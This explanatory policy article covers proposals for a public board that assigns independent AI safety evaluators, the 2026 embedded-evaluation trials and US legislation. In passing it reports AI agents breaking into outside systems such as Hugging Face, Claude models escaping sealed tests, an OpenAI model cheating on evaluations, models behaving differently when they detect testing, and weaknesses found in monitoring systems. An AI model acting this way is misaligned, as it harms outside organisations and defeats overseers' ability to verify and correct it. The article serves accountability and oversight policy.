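# Independent statutory boards for shared pools of AI safety evaluators

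## What such a board would do and why it is proposed

An independent statutory board for AI safety evaluation would be a public body that keeps a shared pool of expert evaluators and sends them into the companies that build the most capable AI models. "Statutory" means that a legislature creates the board by law, so its existence does not depend on the companies' goodwill. At present those companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals; "developers" from here on) mostly decide which outsiders examine their models, what the outsiders may see and how long they may stay. Under the proposal, the board would choose the evaluators instead. No such board appears to exist for AI, and most of what is known about how one might work comes from company auditing, nuclear power, banking and pollution control.

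### What safety evaluators do

A safety evaluator tests a developer's models or checks how the developer manages risk. In the simplest case, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, the evaluator gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure the model's capabilities in areas such as hacking or biology. Others look for misbehaviour, such as lying or doing things that nobody assigned. If tests show that a model is good at hacking, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the public. If they show that it lies, the developer may disclose this or hold back the release.

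Testing shows how a model behaves under test conditions, but it is uncertain how far the results apply outside them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that this is very difficult to establish. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe them off guard. Mallen nonetheless thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

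Auditing a company's practices is a different job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, and because a model that passes every behavioural test can still be stolen if its servers are insecure. So the auditor also reads governance records, examines security and interviews staff. They grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the best practice of early 2026 reached only the lowest level and that the top two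 are not yet feasible.

Embedded evaluation means that outsiders work inside a developer for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, with evaluators able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to staff directly. They can run tests and audit practices, and they may notice things that no one would have thought to document for them. But they also learn many of the developer's secrets and work alongside the people they are judging, so who chooses the evaluators matters more as their access grows.

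### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluation went from a specialist idea to a public promise in seventeen days. Over the preceding summer, AI agents from leading developers had broken into outside systems. In the most notorious case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models and pledging to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would give outsiders similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but cautioned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight.

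On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

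On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. Among other things, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNBC (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what access they would get or whom they would report to. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it reached agreements in November.

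Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) saw the episode as an attempt by the companies to set the terms of their own oversight. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Both can be true, because a company that sincerely wants evaluators may still end up choosing them itself if there is no rule.

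### The conflict of interest

A developer that invites an evaluator can choose the organisation, set the scope of the work and control access, and sometimes pays for the work. Brundage and colleagues note that developers grant non-public access mostly through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result.

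The best documented example is the short time evaluators get to test a model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine its Astra model before public release. SecureBio later disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluator organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs twenty business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this is because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

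A second difficulty is that Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly, and Accenture already had a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success. Under a partnership announced the previous December, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Anthropic's Claude models, and the two companies were forming a joint business group to sell the models to enterprises (Anthropic, 2025). On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". One of their minimum conditions was that the evaluator have no other significant commercial business with AI developers. On its face, the Accenture arrangement fails that condition. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, and it does not claim to have found the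 final answer.

Refusing the developers' money removes only part of the problem. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the best-known nonprofit evaluator, is funded by donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. METR has disclosed that this free computing and its access to unreleased models encourage a cordial relationship with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

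*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists three things that could bias an evaluator's findings: reliance on repeat contracts from one developer, shares in a developer that the evaluator once worked for, and the hope of a job there later. It cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor would ask "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

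A developer's choice of evaluator can also skew what the public learns, even if no one is corrupt or timid. Suppose three honest and competent organisations assess the same safeguard, and one would judge it adequate, another doubtful and the third inadequate. If the developer has some idea of their leanings and can choose among them, the public will read that the safeguard is adequate. Disclosure rules do not prevent this, because there is nothing to disclose.

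The case for such a board rests more on incentives, the terms that a few evaluators have disclosed and the analogy with accounting than on any known instance of an AI evaluator suppressing a result. SecureBio's experience shows a lack of time, which is a different problem from bias. Invited evaluators also do publish findings that reflect badly on developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* mentions METR's finding that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations. But a softened report would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

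Embedded evaluators also depend on the developer's own staff being willing to talk to them, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. In October the company dismissed three employees, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an embedded evaluator whom employees avoid loses much of the advantage of working inside the company.

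### How many evaluators there are

Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Besides METR, they include the nonprofits Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and Redwood Research, and for-profit companies such as Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on tasks from particular industries.

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in the autumn of 2026. Its funding has grown faster. On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, while its 2024 tax filing, which CNBC consulted, shows contributions of $13.6 million for that year. The two figures are not quite comparable, because commitments are promises that may be paid out over several years.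 Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years under their deal, an average of at least $200 million a year. They describe the purpose loosely (Accenture refers to investment "in AI safety"), so some of the money may not go to evaluators. Still, much of the new money is coming through a deal that a developer arranged for itself.

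Money may not be the tightest constraint. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Accenture employs about 799,000 people, but presumably very few of them could assess a frontier model. Requiring independence narrows the field further. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies already. This scarcity is an argument for sharing evaluators between developers, but it also limits what sharing can achieve, because a board that draws on the same few hundred or few thousand people inherits their ties to the companies.

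### The board's four tasks

The board would recruit evaluators from several organisations into one pool and assign each of them to a developer, so that developers no longer choose who evaluates them. Each evaluator would work at one developer for a set period, called a posting, and then move to a different one, because someone who spends years among the same colleagues may come to think like them. The board would pay evaluators from funds that no single developer can withhold.

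These tasks do not guarantee evaluators adequate scope or access. A board could choose excellent people, and a developer could still give them only four days and very little to examine. Kokotajlo argues that the law should both require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it must be. The board would need that sort of legal backing to be of much use.

Most existing proposals do not create a shared pool of evaluators. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation and leaves the parties to find each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that supervises the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators licensed by a government, and several legislatures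 have taken up the idea. Freedman argues for licensing on the grounds that, without government oversight, evaluators would depend on developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The threat of losing a licence should deter the worst of that, but a developer choosing among ten licensed organisations can presumably still hire the most lenient.

Anthropic has come closer than these to the board's task of assigning evaluators. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the same framework would bar financial ties between developers and evaluators and introduce a system for rating and assigning evaluators, expressly to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one.

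Brundage and colleagues would address the same problem by reforming the market through compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods (a set time that must pass before someone moves between a developer and an audit role). These measures are lighter than a new public body. They also avoid giving one institution the power to get every appointment wrong at once, a risk similar to the one that worries Nadella. If leniency results from the terms of engagement, standard terms should be enough, and they would have given SecureBio its twenty days. But if it results from developers choosing their own evaluators, someone else has to choose.

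Nobody seems to have built such a board for AI. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations or specified how extensive they should be, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards for embedded evaluators' access or reporting and no settled funding system.

No such board exists, but a hypothetical one could keep six evaluators at each of six developers, for a total of 36 posts. Filling them would take more than 70 per cent as many people as METR employs full-time in all roles, and the pool would have to be larger than 36 to allow for people between postings. The evaluators would still be few compared with the developers' own staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees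 at four developers, an average of about 93 safety staff at each. At a developer of average size, there would be about fifteen safety staff and more than 450 employees for each evaluator. Three of the four companies said the estimate of safety staff was too low.

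## What the 2026 trials of embedded evaluation showed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work on their internal systems several times, on terms that each company negotiated with each evaluator organisation. A board would replace those terms, which determined who could enter, what they could look at, whom they could talk to and what they could publish.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

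From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to stress-test the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting safeguards in actual use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

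OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays CNBC's reporting, adds the evaluators' explanation that the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency about the system. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But readers cannot judge how far to trust the summary if they cannot find out whether something important is missing. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

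METR had obtained better terms before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In it, METR could state publicly that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, as METR disclosed at the top of the post. So between February and August, METR and OpenAI had three different arrangements for publication. OpenAI may have had a good reason for each, but anyone comparing the three results must first find out what METR was free to write.

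In July and August, OpenAI also admitted three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI dictated the terms and limited the inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The magazine Mother Jones reports that the researchers had two days on site at first and six in the end, or at most eighteen working days among the three of them.

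METR produced a 91-page report, the most comprehensive account of the incident at the time. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth. The weakness of METR's inquiry was its analysis. There was so much material that the researchers handed much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. A larger team or a longer stay would presumably have let people read more of the evidence themselves.

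### The four agreements of November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

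The table combines accounts from Mother Jones, Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*), and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, which quotes the parties' announcements at length. A dash marks a detail missing from all three.

| Evaluator organisation | Length and team | Scope | Access to staff | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
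| Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information; Apollo may explain their effect |
| METR | — | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a broader look at monitoring is still under negotiation | — | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
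| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; team size — | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | No public results about models that exist only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | — | Training runs, examined through the models' internals | — | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| Programme as a whole | In many cases OpenAI approves each team member | First phase; OpenAI plans more | No access to internal Slack messages | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

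(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend.)

Apollo has the most developed terms. It will examine four claims: that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversive behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Together, these claims would make a fairly strong argument that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against the company. The second claim alone would make a much weaker one, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while being tested. Apollo therefore needs training data, records of interventions in training and logs of internal use, and will have access to selected portions of these.

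Apollo's rules on publication are also better than the rules used in the summer. OpenAI may ask it to leave out confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do independently. It will also list the questions it could not assess. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The restriction on employee conversations protects OpenAI from having one employee's hunch presented as fact, but it also gives the company some control over inconvenient testimony.

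METR's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a developer can influence the result by setting the scope of an evaluation. METR may choose its own priorities, searches and experiments, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the one involving Hugging Face. In the week of the announcement, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. An evaluator who studies a single training run will not be able to check that number.

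Goodfire's work looks different in kind because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a board would still have reason to count it as assistance to the developer rather than a check on it.

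The programme gives evaluators much more working time than they had in the summer. METR and Redwood's two researchers spent about six person-weeks on the monitoring system. Apollo's six people will spend roughly a hundred person-weeks if they work full time for four months.

### Employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because employees of a large company do not all have the same access. In October, METR suggested a more usable standard in its proposal for what it called an alignment assessment. Mother Jones describes the proposal as a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents, and OpenAI in its footnote calls it a broad survey of misalignment. METR wrote that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have the same access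 to code and infrastructure as "an employee studying similar questions", including training code and the company's simulation tools.

The comparison with an employee who does similar work answers the objection that no outsider needs to see everything, because OpenAI's own alignment researchers do not see everything either. It also makes the gaps in the November agreements easier to identify. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scope was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work. An alignment researcher at OpenAI presumably reads Slack every day and can ask a colleague a question without seeking permission.

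The restriction on interviews may be the most harmful. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. If OpenAI chooses the interviewees, even in good faith, it will probably choose people who know the subject well. Someone who has noticed something management overlooked is less likely to be on the list, because management does not know there is anything to ask about. If such a person approaches the evaluators, Apollo's agreement requires it to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

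Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. All four are about models, training or tests, so an evaluator could complete any of them without learning whether managers had overruled a safety team to meet a release date.

OpenAI's defence is that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It told NPR that it expected to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns to help the industry settle on good practice. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to obtain company statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The agreements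 largely support her claim, because they give evaluators access to saved checkpoints of unreleased models, records of training interventions and monitoring logs, which is well beyond what an evaluator sees in an ordinary test before release.

The lack of standards explains why the first agreements are cautious and why a company might begin with pilots, but not why Altman promised more. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, and Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord's looser terms. However, the programme falls short of the September pledge on interviews, internal messages and duration. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each participating organisation. Some variation makes sense, because Goodfire needs access to a model's internals more than it needs interviews. But there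 is no such technical reason for the differences in what evaluators may publish.

Apollo Research had asked for "persistent, deep access" in its post of 1 October, which is summarised on the same web page as its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). Four months of access is deep by the standards of 2026 but hardly persistent, since OpenAI will keep training models after Apollo leaves.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

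The three employees OpenAI had dismissed six weeks before the agreements were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In his account, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really dismissed because he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

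Balesni says OpenAI told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

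OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found the policy violations, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also said that it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR altogether.

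The two accounts may describe the same conduct. OpenAI's investigators could regard a message to METR as a breach of policy while Korbak regarded it as part of his job. OpenAI has not made public what any of the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or found a pretext. Who is right matters less for the design of a board than the fact that an employee whose duties included talking to evaluators could, by his own account, lose his job over how he did so.

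The list of approved interviewees does give the employees on it the company's clear permission to talk, although that permission does not specify which subjects are safe. The dismissals and the list both discourage other employees from talking, because anyone who approaches an evaluator uninvited now knows that the evaluator must tell OpenAI before the conversation can go far. Balesni says that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all after Altman's public promise.

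### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic had run a very similar exercise some months before OpenAI's. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and had also found several new vulnerabilities. METR also regularly reviews Anthropic's risk reports. On 20 October it published a review of the company's analysis of misalignment in high-stakes settings, and on 5 November a review of the section on risks from AI that automates AI research. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR was also investigating how Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into other organisations' systems.

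After the September pledges, Anthropic offered more than OpenAI did. Besides the Accenture deal, which included employee-level access, Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work, which would remove one of the objections to the Accenture deal. By mid-October it had also given a six-person METR team employee-level access, according to security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

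"Employee-level" access can still vary a good deal. The terms at OpenAI look restrictive partly because OpenAI and Apollo published so many of them, and a broad promise nearly always looks better than a detailed contract. Ranking the two developers fairly would require knowing whether METR's six can read Anthropic's internal messages, interview anyone they like and disclose redactions.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people could do the job on any terms. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," he said. He expects a small team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training documents and incident reports while also designing its own tests. Large banks, he notes, get rotating teams of resident examiners who can rely on decades of established procedure. His objection applies equally to the hypothetical board described earlier,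 which would also keep six evaluators at each developer. Permanent posts would ease the problem somewhat, because evaluators who stayed would not have to relearn the company's systems for every assessment. Six posts filled all year would also provide about 310 person-weeks, three times what Apollo had in its four months at OpenAI, though the evaluators would still have to leave most documents unread.

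Google and Meta worked with METR in the pilot of February and March. Like the other signatories of the White House accord, they can decide how long an evaluator stays and how much access the evaluator gets.

### What a law could settle

Most of the written terms in these agreements could become legal requirements. The choice of evaluators is the simplest to change. A statute could let the board pick the team and let the developer object to an individual for a stated reason, such as a failed security check or a job offer from a rival. The board would make the final decision. The statute could also set a minimum length for each posting. Neither change depends on the developer's goodwill once the evaluators are inside the company.

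Access needs more care because any list of systems in a statute would soon be out of date. METR's standard avoids this by giving the evaluator whatever an employee studying the same question would have, including messages and code, unless the developer can justify an exception. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property protection. A board could accept the same three grounds but decide for itself whether one applies, which could change the outcome considerably. Reuters reported in October that developers fear evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, so developers would use the exceptions often.

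The law could also give evaluators the right to disclose that a developer has redacted something and to explain how much the redaction matters. Apollo already has this right, and METR had something like it in the spring, so there is little reason to think it would endanger a developer's secrets. The scope of evaluations is harder to legislate. A statute can require every evaluation to check whether the developer keeps its own safety commitments. None of OpenAI's four agreements requires this. But legislators cannot predict which training runs or incidents will deserve attention two years later, and somebody other than the developer would have to choose those.

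A law could allow evaluators to interview any employee privately, forbid retaliation and require developers to state in writing what staff may share. A written rule would have helped both sides in Korbak's case by making it clear whether he had broken it. But these measures would not make anyone candid. Employees who know that outsiders can read their messages may have awkward conversations in person instead, and a manager can answer every question truthfully while leaving out whatever the evaluator did not ask about.

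Evaluators also depend on practical help that is difficult to define in a statute. They need someone to explain an unfamiliar codebase and point out which of many documents matter. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it, so their findings applied to the version in place up to 21 July. If a developer doesn't tell evaluators about such changes as they happen, it can comply with every request and still leave them studying a system it no longer uses.

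All of the trials took place at companies that had agreed to them, so they are limited evidence of how a compulsory system would work. OpenAI and Anthropic had public reasons to be generous in the autumn of 2026, and a developer that had fought the law creating the board might hand over only the legal minimum. On the other hand, legal protection might make employees more willing to talk than they were at OpenAI after the dismissals. We cannot tell from the trials which effect would be larger, so it would be unwise to draft the statute on the assumption that developers will be as helpful under compulsion as they were when they volunteered.

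## Choosing the board's legal form and powers

A legislature that wants to send evaluators into AI developers that don't want them must decide what kind of body will send them and what that body may demand. American legislators, officials and companies proposed several kinds of body in 2026, and a few states passed laws. The schemes are easiest to compare by who chooses the evaluators, who employs them, who pays them and who can make a developer let them in. Most let the developer choose the evaluators.

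### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The idea of licensing private evaluators owes much to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to account. According to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. They argue that competing private verifiers could revise their methods as it changes. Fathom turned a version of the idea into model legislation.

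The fullest version is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations. The bill would place the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

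Section 5 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires each developer it covers to retain an "independent verification organization" that holds a federal licence. The developer alone chooses which one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes it as a licensed organisation "of its choice".

Section 4 sets a lighter duty for "large" developers, whose revenue exceeds $50 million and whose development spending is at least $1 billion over the same period. They must "retain a third party" for an annual audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. A licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough, which under the bill means a model's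 expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Very large developers would need both an auditor and a licensed verifier.

The bill is much stronger on the verifier's access than on how the verifier is chosen. A very large developer must give its verifier access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, and may impose only "narrowly tailored" security rules. The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and must describe any material limits on its work. A developer that refuses access risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Evaluators in the 2026 trials had to negotiate for all of these terms.

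The sponsors have also tried to deter leniency. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to remedy it adequately. Fathom supports the bill partly because verifiers would compete on methods and the government could remove those whose work proved inadequate. But the government would first have to discover that a verifier had been too lenient. Unless a disaster revealed it, that would take a second opinion from someone equally expert. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct, so a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

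One clause might let the government get around the developer's choice of verifier. The Under Secretary may at any time require "a licensed IVO" (independent verification organisation) to prepare a report in order to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The clause does not require this to be the verifier the developer retained, so the Under Secretary could try to send in a different one. The developer might well contest that reading in court. Even if the government won, an occasional second opinion would be a weaker protection than having the verifier chosen independently at the start.

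Licensing uses organisations that already exist, so it should bring in expertise faster than a new public body could. Even so, if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, and the Department of Commerce took the full 180 days to write licensing rules and licensed a verifier the next day, the largest developers would have until the summer of 2028 to retain one. Section 7 would sensibly require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on threats to the verifiers' independence from the industry, but developers would still choose their own verifiers.

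### Audit duties, registers and voluntary schemes in the states

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must hire an outside auditor of their choice each year to check their compliance. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, must be given all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security protocols (DLA Piper, 2026).

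Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, which makes audit duties look politically feasible, although the companies might have been less supportive if the state had chosen the auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the statute requires an audit from a profession that does not yet exist. An audit duty creates immediate demand for evaluators but does not by itself increase their number. If suitable auditors are scarce in 2028, developers may have to take whoever is available. But scarcity might also help auditors stay independent, because an auditor with other clients waiting can more easily risk offending one.

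SB 813 is one of two laws California enacted on 9 September. The office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Designation officially recognises an evaluator but does not assign it to a particular company. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require any developer to engage a verifier. A verifier may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

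An earlier version of SB 813, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model if a private body had certified it. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but does not decide the case. The legislature also dropped a proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated the verifiers. Fathom sponsored the bill, and various technology trade associations opposed it at one stage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

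The second Californian law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before selling or conducting audits of AI systems' compliance with state law. The full text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), has useful rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job at a company while auditing it. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait twelve months after leaving the company before auditing it. Licensed accountants may follow their own professional rules instead. The law does not specify who selects the auditor, so in practice the company under audit will.

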